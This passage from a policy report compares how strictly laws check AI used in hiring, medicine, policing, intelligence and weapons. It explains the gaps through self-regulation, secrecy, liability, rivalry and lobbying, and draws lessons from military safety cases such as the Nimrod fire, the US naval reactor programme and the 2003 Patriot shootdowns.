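| Medical devices that need FDA permission | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Hiring software | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Policing and migration | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Weapons, in states bound by Article 36 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Intelligence work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An aviation authority must approve a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, and investigators normally publish their findings after a crash. Medical devices lose a point because the FDA authorises most AI devices by comparing them with an older product. Hiring software scores zero for independence because its provider assesses it, but the EU's public register will list it and regulators can fine the provider.

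Weapons score 2 for compulsion because Article 36 requires a review. Experts know of fewer than 20 states that carry out reviews, so most states would lose both points if the table scored practice instead of law. Intelligence work gets its only point because victims may be able to bring a human rights case afterwards. A Dutch intelligence service would score higher because of its national law on data and algorithms.

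Another scorer could easily rate a use a point or two higher or lower, so the order is more reliable than the totals. Checks are strictest where companies sell to the public, and much lighter where the user is a part of the state that can arrest, spy or fight. On paper, weapons score no worse than policing. Intelligence work scores worst, although it rarely kills anyone directly.

### The exceptions for police and migration authorities

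The AI Act regulates AI used by police and migration authorities less strictly than AI used by employers, but more strictly than AI used by armies. Suppliers to police and migration authorities must meet the same requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight as makers of hiring software, but the public will learn much less about their systems. Under Article 49, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read these systems' entries in the EU register, whereas anyone will be able to look up a hiring product.

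An authority with emergency permission to use a system before its conformity assessment may also be exempt from sending regulators the results of its fundamental rights assessment. In Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou counts these provisions among the Act's "numerous exceptions for law enforcement". She considers the Act's requirements very basic even without these exceptions.

### Legal competence

The EU can legislate only where its members have given it the power, and the EU treaty leaves national security to them. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of a second treaty, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to support its single market. The EU cites the same article as the basis for the July 2026 amendment. On this explanation, the Act covers hiring software because companies sell it across borders, and leaves out armies because they fall outside the EU's powers.

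South Korea's parliament has full power over the country's armed forces but still excluded defence, and the Canadian government proposed to do the same. A legislature's lack of power over the armed forces therefore cannot explain every exclusion.

Colorado and California had much the same power over defence contractors, but Colorado excluded much of their work from its AI law and California did not. States can regulate federal contractors like any other company unless a federal statute prevents it, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a ruling on a lawsuit against a military contractor. During the Second World War, the Court even let Pennsylvania enforce its milk prices against a dairy that supplied a military base.

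Even in the EU, the treaty explains only part of the exclusion. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no general exclusion for national security, although the treaty was the same then. The treaty also leaves member states free to fill the gap with their own laws. Legislators have done something similar for transport by putting the requirements for high-risk AI into the laws that already govern each kind of vehicle, so Constantino and van der Linden see no real exemption there. The EU's July amendment, for instance, also changed the regulation on civil aviation. Legal competence can explain why the EU did not regulate armies, but not why national parliaments have not passed an equivalent law for their own armies.

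### A state that regulates itself

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, argue that public bodies have more reason than companies to resist regulation. A company that needs a new filter can often pay for it by raising prices, whereas the manager of a public power plant has to persuade politicians to provide the money. A public body also has less to lose by breaking the rules, since it has no shareholders and few competitors. Regulators gain little by fining the taxpayers they are supposed to protect, and they cannot credibly threaten to close a public body. Konisky and Teodoro give the example of the Environmental Protection Agency, which could hardly put the US Navy out of business.

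If they are right, public bodies should break rules more often than companies that do the same work, and regulators should punish public bodies less, even where there are no secrets or enemies. The two political scientists tested this by comparing public and private facilities in the EPA's records. The air pollution records covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11 per cent of the plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals. The drinking water records covered 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned about 89 per cent of those.

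In a given year, about 11 per cent of the plants and hospitals broke some air pollution rule, and about 5 per cent were "high-priority violators", usually for exceeding pollution limits. Water utilities averaged 0.15 health violations a year, such as too much of a contaminant, and 0.69 monitoring violations, such as a missed water test. The researchers estimated the effect of public ownership while allowing for other differences, including past violations, facility size and local poverty.

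| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the air rules | About 9 per cent more likely | Yes |
| High-priority violation of the air rules | About 20 per cent more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14 per cent more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29 per cent more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air breach | About 1 per cent less likely | No |
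| Fine after an air breach | About 20 per cent less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The evidence that public facilities break the rules more often is stronger than the evidence that they escape punishment, for which only the result on fines is statistically significant. The differences are also fairly small in absolute terms. Public ownership meant about one extra facility in every hundred committed some breach of the air rules. When the researchers added other kinds of facility to the air pollution analysis, public ones still did worse, but the difference could have been due to chance.

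Davies and Probst's *Regulating Government* reports a similar pattern under another American law, the Clean Water Act. Public bodies were more likely than private ones to violate the act, and they accounted for two-thirds of the major facilities in significant non-compliance.

### From power plants to armies

Very little of this evidence concerns the federal government, let alone its armed forces. Konisky and Teodoro's data included only 15 federal power plants, 49 federal hospitals and 73 federal water utilities. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments.

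Parts of the mechanism are probably stronger for an army. No regulator can close an army or find another supplier of national defence, and the defence minister usually sits in the cabinet that proposes new laws. But a defence ministry may find it easier than a town waterworks to get money for compliance.

The study also measured how public bodies behave under laws that already apply to them, so it doesn't directly explain why legislators exclude armies. The older case of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, is more helpful. The Authority resisted environmental laws that blocked its Tellico Dam. It lost a series of disputes with regulators and in court, but eventually got an exemption from Congress. An army with allies in government can ask for an exclusion before the law passes.

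Two other cases fit the pattern. Canada's bill would have excluded everything under the defence minister's control, including payroll software that held no military secrets. Japan's AI law has no defence exclusion, perhaps because it sets no penalties and so gives the government little reason to exempt itself.

But governments do not always regulate themselves leniently. The AI Act requires public bodies to assess how their high-risk systems will affect people's rights, while most private employers do not have to. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 keeps the Pentagon's routine payroll and logistics software under the ordinary federal rules but exempts its command systems. The Pentagon runs both, so the fact that governments regulate themselves cannot fully explain the difference.

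### Victims who cannot vote or sue

Patients, passengers and job applicants can usually complain to their elected representatives and sue the company that harmed them, but when a foreign army destroys a family's farm truck, the family can do neither in practice.

Lawsuits give companies a reason to test even where no regulator requires it. Suppose the hypothetical company adapts its vision model to read X-rays, and the model has a fault that will injure ten patients, each of whom would win €200,000 in court. A test that costs €300,000 has an even chance of finding the fault in time, so it would save the company €1 million in damages on average. If nobody could sue, the test would save no damages, and the company might skip it.

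If this explanation is right, checks should be stricter or looser depending on who might be hurt, even when the same organisation uses the same software. Border systems seem to fit, because most of the people they flag cannot vote in the EU. But the AI Act hides police systems from the public in the same way, even though many of the people the police investigate can vote.

Soldiers are a better test, because they can vote but often cannot sue. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for negligence much as they would sue a private person, but it excludes claims arising from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces in wartime. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court added a much broader exception that bars service members from suing the government over any injury connected with their service, even in peacetime.

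The Feres doctrine can reach a long way from the battlefield. Cameron Beck, an Air Force sergeant, was riding his motorcycle home for lunch in Missouri when a government employee distracted by her phone turned in front of him. He died at the scene. The lower courts dismissed his widow's lawsuit because of Feres, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear it. Sotomayor (2025), in *Beck v. United States*, agreed that Feres was hard to justify but thought that Congress should be the one to change it. In a dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas listed the Court's three reasons for the doctrine:

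- The relationship between soldiers and the government is distinctively federal.
- Soldiers and their families already receive disability and death benefits.
- Lawsuits would involve judges in sensitive military affairs and could harm discipline.

The Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Feres Doctrine* (2026) estimates that the doctrine affects about 1.33 million active-duty service members and 770,000 members of the National Guard and reserves. Congress has considered several bills to limit or reverse it, but in 2019 agreed only to payments for some medical malpractice cases, outside the ordinary system of lawsuits. Soldiers can vote, but this has not been enough to get them the legal protection that civilians have.

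### Suing the supplier instead

An injured soldier may still be able to sue the company that made faulty equipment. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. The Supreme Court held that suppliers are protected from such claims if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about the equipment's dangers.

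This defence generally does not cover a stock model or a defect that the specifications did not mention. If the hypothetical company sold the US Army its standard vision model and the model marked an American truck as hostile, soldiers injured as a result might be able to sue. The company would be much safer if the army had specified the training images and the company had warned that they showed hardly any American trucks. The defence therefore gives a supplier some reason to disclose its test results.

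Lower courts had gone further, using the combatant activities exception to protect contractors working alongside the armed forces in war. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach in April 2026, by six votes to three. Winston Hencely, a soldier, had suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries when a Taliban operative blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016. The bomber worked there for a subcontractor of the military contractor Fluor, and the army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him properly. The Court let Hencely's lawsuit against Fluor go ahead because the military had neither ordered nor authorised that failure. Justice Samuel Alito objected that a trial could expose sensitive documents and force commanders to defend wartime decisions in court.

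Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that defence contractors would reconsider their approach to risk and pricing. That supports the idea that liability changes what companies do, though a contractor might charge more instead of testing more. Congress could also pass a law restoring the wider protection, which the Congressional Research Service lists as an option in an August 2026 note on the ruling.

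The ruling helps the family with the farm truck much less. The government is still immune from lawsuits over combat, and the family would probably need classified records to show that the supplier had not followed its instructions.

Liability convincingly explains why civilian makers test more than military ones. It explains less well why legislators require less review of military systems, because legislators who knew that victims could not sue would have more reason to require checks beforehand. Courts and legislators also chose to limit these lawsuits, so the limits are part of the lenient treatment that needs explaining.

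### Secrecy

Anyone who tests a targeting system or reads the test report learns how to defeat it. If legislators were mainly worried about this, they would keep the tests but restrict who sees the results.

The AI Act keeps the register entries for police and migration authorities' AI systems secret, but those systems must still meet its requirements on accuracy and data. If the entries were public, a smuggler could learn that the watchtowers work badly in fog and wait for fog.

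Secrecy is a poor explanation for removing the tests themselves. The Pentagon's test office has evaluated classified weapons for decades, and Sweden has a weapons review body that is separate from both the armed forces and the government. Secrecy also cannot explain why the AI Act's exclusion covers software that counts trucks in a supply depot, unless the count is secret.

Secrecy is a better explanation for differences in review within the Pentagon. Command systems hold more secrets than payroll software, which may be one reason the ordinary federal rules cover only the payroll software. But secrecy doesn't explain why command systems aren't required to go through an equally strict classified procedure instead.

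### Military rivalry

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams cut their precautions because caution makes them more likely to lose. If governments behave the same way, checks would be lightest in the countries with the most dangerous rivals and would loosen as a rivalry grows.

Recent American policy fits the prediction about timing. The Pentagon halved its test office and set up a board to waive Pentagon rules while its leaders described AI as a race. But the administration also objects to bureaucracy in fields where the United States has no military rival, so it might have cut the office anyway.

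Rivalry explains differences between countries less well. Brazil's AI bill excludes national defence, though Brazil is in no arms race comparable to the one between the United States and China. Ukraine was at war when it endorsed the declaration on responsible military AI that the United States and China declined to sign. Article 36, which requires states to review their weapons, dates from 1977, during the Cold War, when rivalry should have made governments least willing to accept such a duty. It left each state in charge of its own reviews, which probably made it easier to accept.

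### Lobbying while the law is drafted

The draft AI Act changed a great deal during 2021, although the treaties, the need for secrecy and the immunity of armies changed little. In April the European Commission proposed excluding AI used for military purposes, and by late November the Council's draft also excluded AI used for national security. If lobbying shapes exclusions, changes like this should follow requests from people who can influence the text.

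The records largely support this. France and other governments that wanted a wide exclusion negotiated the law themselves. Civil society groups asked for a narrower exclusion, but they had no vote and their request failed. It is still unclear which government first asked for the national security wording.

Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission wanted to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as analysing CVs, grading school exams and assessing loan applications. The delay became law in 2026 and gives companies 16 more months for such systems, whereas the military exclusion has no end date. The official reason for the delay was that standards and national authorities were not ready, so it is unclear how much companies' lobbying contributed. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed simplifying the EU's rules on medical devices and reducing the burden they impose, which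 shows that checks can be relaxed even in the sectors where they are strictest.

Lobbying cannot explain why the Commission excluded military systems from its first draft, before the Council had begun to amend it. Nor does lobbying explain why the governments wanted the exclusion.

### Which explanations fit

Self-regulation and secrecy together best explain the differences between sectors. Self-regulation fits the fact that scores fall from hiring software to the uses that the state controls. Secrecy fits the fact that most requirements still apply to police systems, but without public disclosure. Neither explains why hiring software has no independent reviewer. The AI Act's extra duties for public bodies also count against any simple explanation based on self-regulation.

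Drafting politics better explain differences between countries and between successive drafts of the same law. Legal competence matters for the EU and the Council of Europe, whose founding statute keeps it out of national defence. Elsewhere, citing competence mostly restates the law, because a parliament that excludes its own army had the power to include it. Citing victims' inability to sue also mostly restates the law as an explanation of the rules, though it helps explain how suppliers behave. Rivalry explains the recent American changes better than it explains exclusions in countries with no comparable rival.

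None of the six predicts that weapons will score higher than intelligence work. Weapons probably score higher because governments also want limits on the weapons their enemies use. A state that accepts a duty to review its own weapons can ask other states to do the same, and its soldiers benefit if those states comply. No treaty provision like Article 36 covers intelligence services, perhaps because the people they watch have no armed forces whose restraint they could offer in return.

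## What happened where armed forces ran their own safety checks

Armed forces checked the safety of their own aircraft, reactors and missiles long before they had AI, and civilian safety law left out much of that equipment too. Public inquiries have described how some of those checks worked in far more detail than anyone has published about reviews of military AI.

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, does not apply to "state aircraft", which include military, customs and police aircraft. Governments promise only to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their state aircraft. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Annual Safety Review 2024* (2025) states that the regulator does not oversee military flights.

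Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes every exclusively military system, without anyone having to show a need. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, has a narrower exemption. It lets a member state exempt certain substances in specific cases where this is necessary for defence. A missile maker that needs a restricted coating must therefore have its government exempt that coating, and the maker's other chemicals stay under the law. American workplace safety law also exempts only part of what the armed forces do, leaving out "militarily unique" equipment and operations, such as the cramped engine rooms of warships, according to Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026) in *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*.

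### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling, collected in a bay next to a fuel tank and touched a very hot air duct. Nobody had shot at the aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech that the fire broke out in a place the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

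From September 2002, Ministry of Defence regulations required a safety case for military aircraft, a documented argument that identifies the hazards and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the ministry's project team did the third. QinetiQ, another defence company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books.

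The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and the fire risk from the duct was in both groups. The company deliberately did not tell its customer how much it had left undone. The project team failed to read the reports carefully and later rated the fire risk "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

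Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss. He found that so many people had failed at once mainly because most of them assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. But engineers had introduced the design flaws in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, and the long record showed only that fuel and heat had not yet met in a dangerous place. A duct had already ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004.

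The other reason was money. The part of the ministry that supported aircraft in service was trying to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years, and repeated reorganisations distracted its staff from safety. A 1998 report on the Nimrod had warned about shrinking resources and growing demands.

Critics of military self-review can fairly cite the Nimrod case, but it also casts doubt on the idea that civilian paperwork would fix the problem. The Nimrod had a compulsory assessment, a responsible manufacturer and an outside adviser. The hypothetical company that assesses its own border watchtowers under the AI Act could fail in the same way.

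### The Military Aviation Authority and the accident rate

The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority on 1 April 2010 to regulate air safety across all three services. The Ministry of Defence (2016) reported that it had accepted 62 of the review's 84 recommendations in full and 18 in principle. One of the four it rejected would have put the Authority in charge of releasing aircraft into service, a job that stayed with the armed services. The Authority can still set rules, inspect and take enforcement action.

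Civilians occasionally check the work of the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). The MAA External Audit Panel (2017) had nine members, some from the civil aviation regulator and the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. An earlier panel, in 2014, judged the Authority effective and found that the ministry had implemented Haddon-Cave's recommendations as intended.

The best available accident figures are for helicopters. Bushby, Powell-Dunford and Porter (2018), in *UK Military Rotary-Wing Accidents*, counted 53 serious accidents between 2000 and 2015. The rate was 2.81 per 100,000 flying hours before the Haddon-Cave report and 1.24 after it.

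Those rates imply about 44 accidents before the report and 9 after it, compared with the 20 or so expected after it at the old rate. Chance alone would seldom cause a fall that large. But British forces left Iraq and wound down their fighting in Afghanistan during the same years, so crews may have been flying in safer conditions. In 43 per cent of the accidents, investigators found spatial disorientation, in which pilots lose their sense of the aircraft's position or movement. Better training might help prevent that, but better safety cases would do little. Bushby and colleagues claim only that the fall and the reforms happened at about the same time.

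The Authority is now part of the ministry's Defence Safety Authority, which also covers land, sea and other hazards. The *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2025) records three safety-related deaths of service personnel in the year to March 2025, two of them in air accidents. At the end of that year, 490 recommendations from investigations remained open, down from 543 a year earlier. According to the report, staff shortages were compromising safety in several fields, including air operations. The ministry's senior safety committee had too little control over money to change much, and officials had closed many of its actions "without comment".

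One passage describes a failure that closely resembles the Nimrod case. The ministry was reorganising again, and its rules required it to assess how the changes would affect safety. Officials began that assessment less than a month before they completed the first phase of the reorganisation, too late to influence the decisions. This time the ministry had a regulator, which made the failure public.

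### The American naval reactor programme

The US Navy has powered submarines and aircraft carriers with nuclear reactors since the 1950s. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) counted 97 reactors in operation in December 2024 and more than 7,600 reactor-years of experience (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief* reports a later Navy count of more than 7,700. None of the Navy's reactors is publicly known to have had an accident that released harmful radiation.

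The Navy still lost two nuclear submarines, the Thresher in 1963 and the Scorpion in 1968, with 228 people killed. A Navy inquiry concluded that piping on the Thresher had probably failed, and that the flooding shut down the reactor and left the submarine without the power to surface. In response, the Navy started SUBSAFE, a separate programme that certifies the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let it surface.

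Most descriptions of the reactor programme credit the same few features. A headquarters staff of nuclear engineers makes all major technical decisions, from design to training and maintenance, so a fleet commander has no authority to relax a reactor standard to get a submarine to sea sooner. Headquarters also posts its own representatives at shipyards and laboratories. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that these representatives work as full-time auditors at each shipyard, in addition to an audit team that is separate from the radiation control staff.

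Directors serve for a long time. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the programme, ran it for more than 33 years. An executive order that President Reagan signed as Rickover retired (Reagan Library, 1982) sets the director's term at eight years, twice a president's. The secretaries of the Navy and of energy can end it early only if both agree. The text in the U.S. Code also requires the director to have technical experience of naval reactors and to lead the programme in both departments. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, Houston (2026) told senators that he still personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, as Rickover did.

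Even so, the same organisation designs the reactors, buys them, trains the crews and judges whether everything is safe, so the programme is not independent in the ordinary sense. Most of the evidence for its success also comes from the programme itself, though outsiders have checked some of it. In 2025 the programme found no cobalt-60, the main radioactive substance it looks for, in any of 1,306 samples of harbour sediment. Surveys by states and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have matched the Navy's results, but the EPA published its most recent ones in 2005.

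The programme also has strong reasons of its own to be careful. Sailors sleep near the reactor, and an accident could lead foreign governments to close their ports to American warships. An army whose targeting software fails abroad may face much less pressure to be careful.

NASA looked to the Navy for help after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that budget cuts had left NASA's safety staff short of resources, independence and authority. A Department of Energy publication discussing the inquiry praises the Navy for making programme managers ask a separate technical authority before they waive a specification. Though a civilian agency, NASA had let cost and schedule weaken its checks, much as the British ministry had.

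### An outside board without the power to license

American nuclear weapons are made in laboratories and factories that belong to the Department of Energy, a civilian department. For decades the department and its predecessors supervised safety there largely by themselves and in secret. After contamination and dangerous conditions at the plants came to light in the 1980s, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. Congress excluded naval reactors from the board's oversight.

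The board's technical staff can inspect the sites, and its five members can send the energy secretary formal recommendations, which the secretary must publicly accept or reject. But unlike the civilian nuclear regulator, the board cannot license a plant, fine a contractor or order anyone to stop work. Its influence depends on expert arguments and on the embarrassment of ignoring them.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board also needs enough members for a quorum. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), from Congress's investigative office, reported that by August 2025 only two of the five seats were filled, one short of a quorum. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the acting chairman's term ended in October, which left one member. The board kept examining safety at places like the plutonium plant at Los Alamos. But The Spokesman-Review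 reported that month that after a year without a quorum the board could offer "only nonbinding advice", and would lose the power to make formal recommendations by January 2026 unless the government appointed new members. An administration can evidently weaken an outside reviewer by leaving seats empty, without repealing any law.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that can identify targets and fire at them automatically, with a crew supervising. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one unit destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

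A British board of inquiry explained the first case in findings that the Ministry of Defence published in 2004. The software mistook the descending Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars, because the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have answered a coded radio signal, had probably failed. The battery was working without its usual links to other units, so nobody else could correct the mistake. Its crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

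In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. The system had done well against its intended targets, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, so the system had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. If there were three million, an error rate of one in a million would still produce three such mistakes.

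The panel also found that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many earlier training exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it. The armed forces had test results that pointed to a serious weakness, but fielded the system anyway.

A traditional legal review of the Patriot missile system would probably not have prevented the deaths. Patriot can attack lawful targets, and shooting down an ally by mistake does not in itself breach the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. The deaths resulted from a technical and organisational failure, which someone other than a lawyer had to be responsible for preventing.

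### What separated the better checks from the worse ones

The table compares the cases by whether the reviewers were independent, whether they used their expertise, and whether they could stop the work.

| Case | Independent of those who wanted the system? | Expertise used? | Power to stop work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod safety case, 2001 to 2005 | On paper, through QinetiQ | No; people signed reports they had not read | Yes, by refusing to sign | Fatal fire |
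| Military Aviation Authority, since 2010 | Partly; it belongs to the ministry | Largely, despite staff shortages | Yes, through enforcement | Fewer helicopter accidents, cause uncertain |
| Naval reactor programme | From fleet commanders, but not from the builders | Yes | Yes | No known harmful reactor accident |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Yes | Yes, while it has members and staff | No | Advice that the department can reject |
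| Patriot before 2003 | Unclear | Exercises revealed the fault | Nobody used it in time | Two friendly aircraft shot down |

Formal independence is a poor guide on its own to whether a safety check will work. QinetiQ was formally independent and still signed off the Nimrod safety case, while the naval reactor programme judges its own designs and has the best record in the table. Knowledge of the system isn't enough either. BAE Systems had every opportunity to understand the Nimrod, and Patriot's users had seen its identification problems in exercises.

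In the naval programme, unlike in the other cases, the people who understood the reactors also had the authority to refuse, and a long fixed term protected their director from superiors in a hurry. In the Nimrod case, the people with authority to refuse were trying to save money and left the safety analysis to a contractor. The nuclear safety board has the knowledge and is independent, but somebody else makes the decision.

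Waivers may be the most useful thing to examine in a military AI programme, because they show whether safety or speed takes priority when the two conflict. In the Navy's system, a manager who wants a waiver has to persuade engineers whose job is safety. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board instead gives the power to waive internal rules to officials whose job is to speed up AI. The Pentagon's operational test office is independent and expert, but it cannot by itself stop a weapon from entering service.

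### Why these cases are weak evidence about AI

These cases are a poor sample because they were chosen for being famous. People remember the Nimrod for its crash and the naval reactors for their lack of accidents, but there has been no public inquiry into the hundreds of ordinary military safety reviews. A different famous example could reverse the lesson. The Soviet navy also supervised its own reactors, and one of them exploded during refuelling in 1985, killing ten people.

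Even the naval record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk was constant, 7,700 reactor-years without an accident is still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of one accident in about 2,600 reactor-years. With 97 reactors running, that would mean an accident roughly every 26 years.

Reactors are also easier to learn from than AI models. The Navy's reactors have nearly all used pressurised water since the 1950s, and the core of a Virginia-class submarine should last the ship's whole planned life of 33 years, so experience with one reactor helps engineers judge the next. An army might retrain a vision model several times in a month, and an enemy might change what its targets look like, so a clean record from last year could be as misleading as the Nimrod's 30-year record.

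Failures of military AI are also harder to notice. Instruments detect tiny amounts of radiation, and a burning aircraft is obvious, but an army may record a strike on a wrongly labelled truck as a success. The naval programme works partly by following up even the smallest audit findings, and an army cannot copy that until it can find out which of its targets were mistakes.
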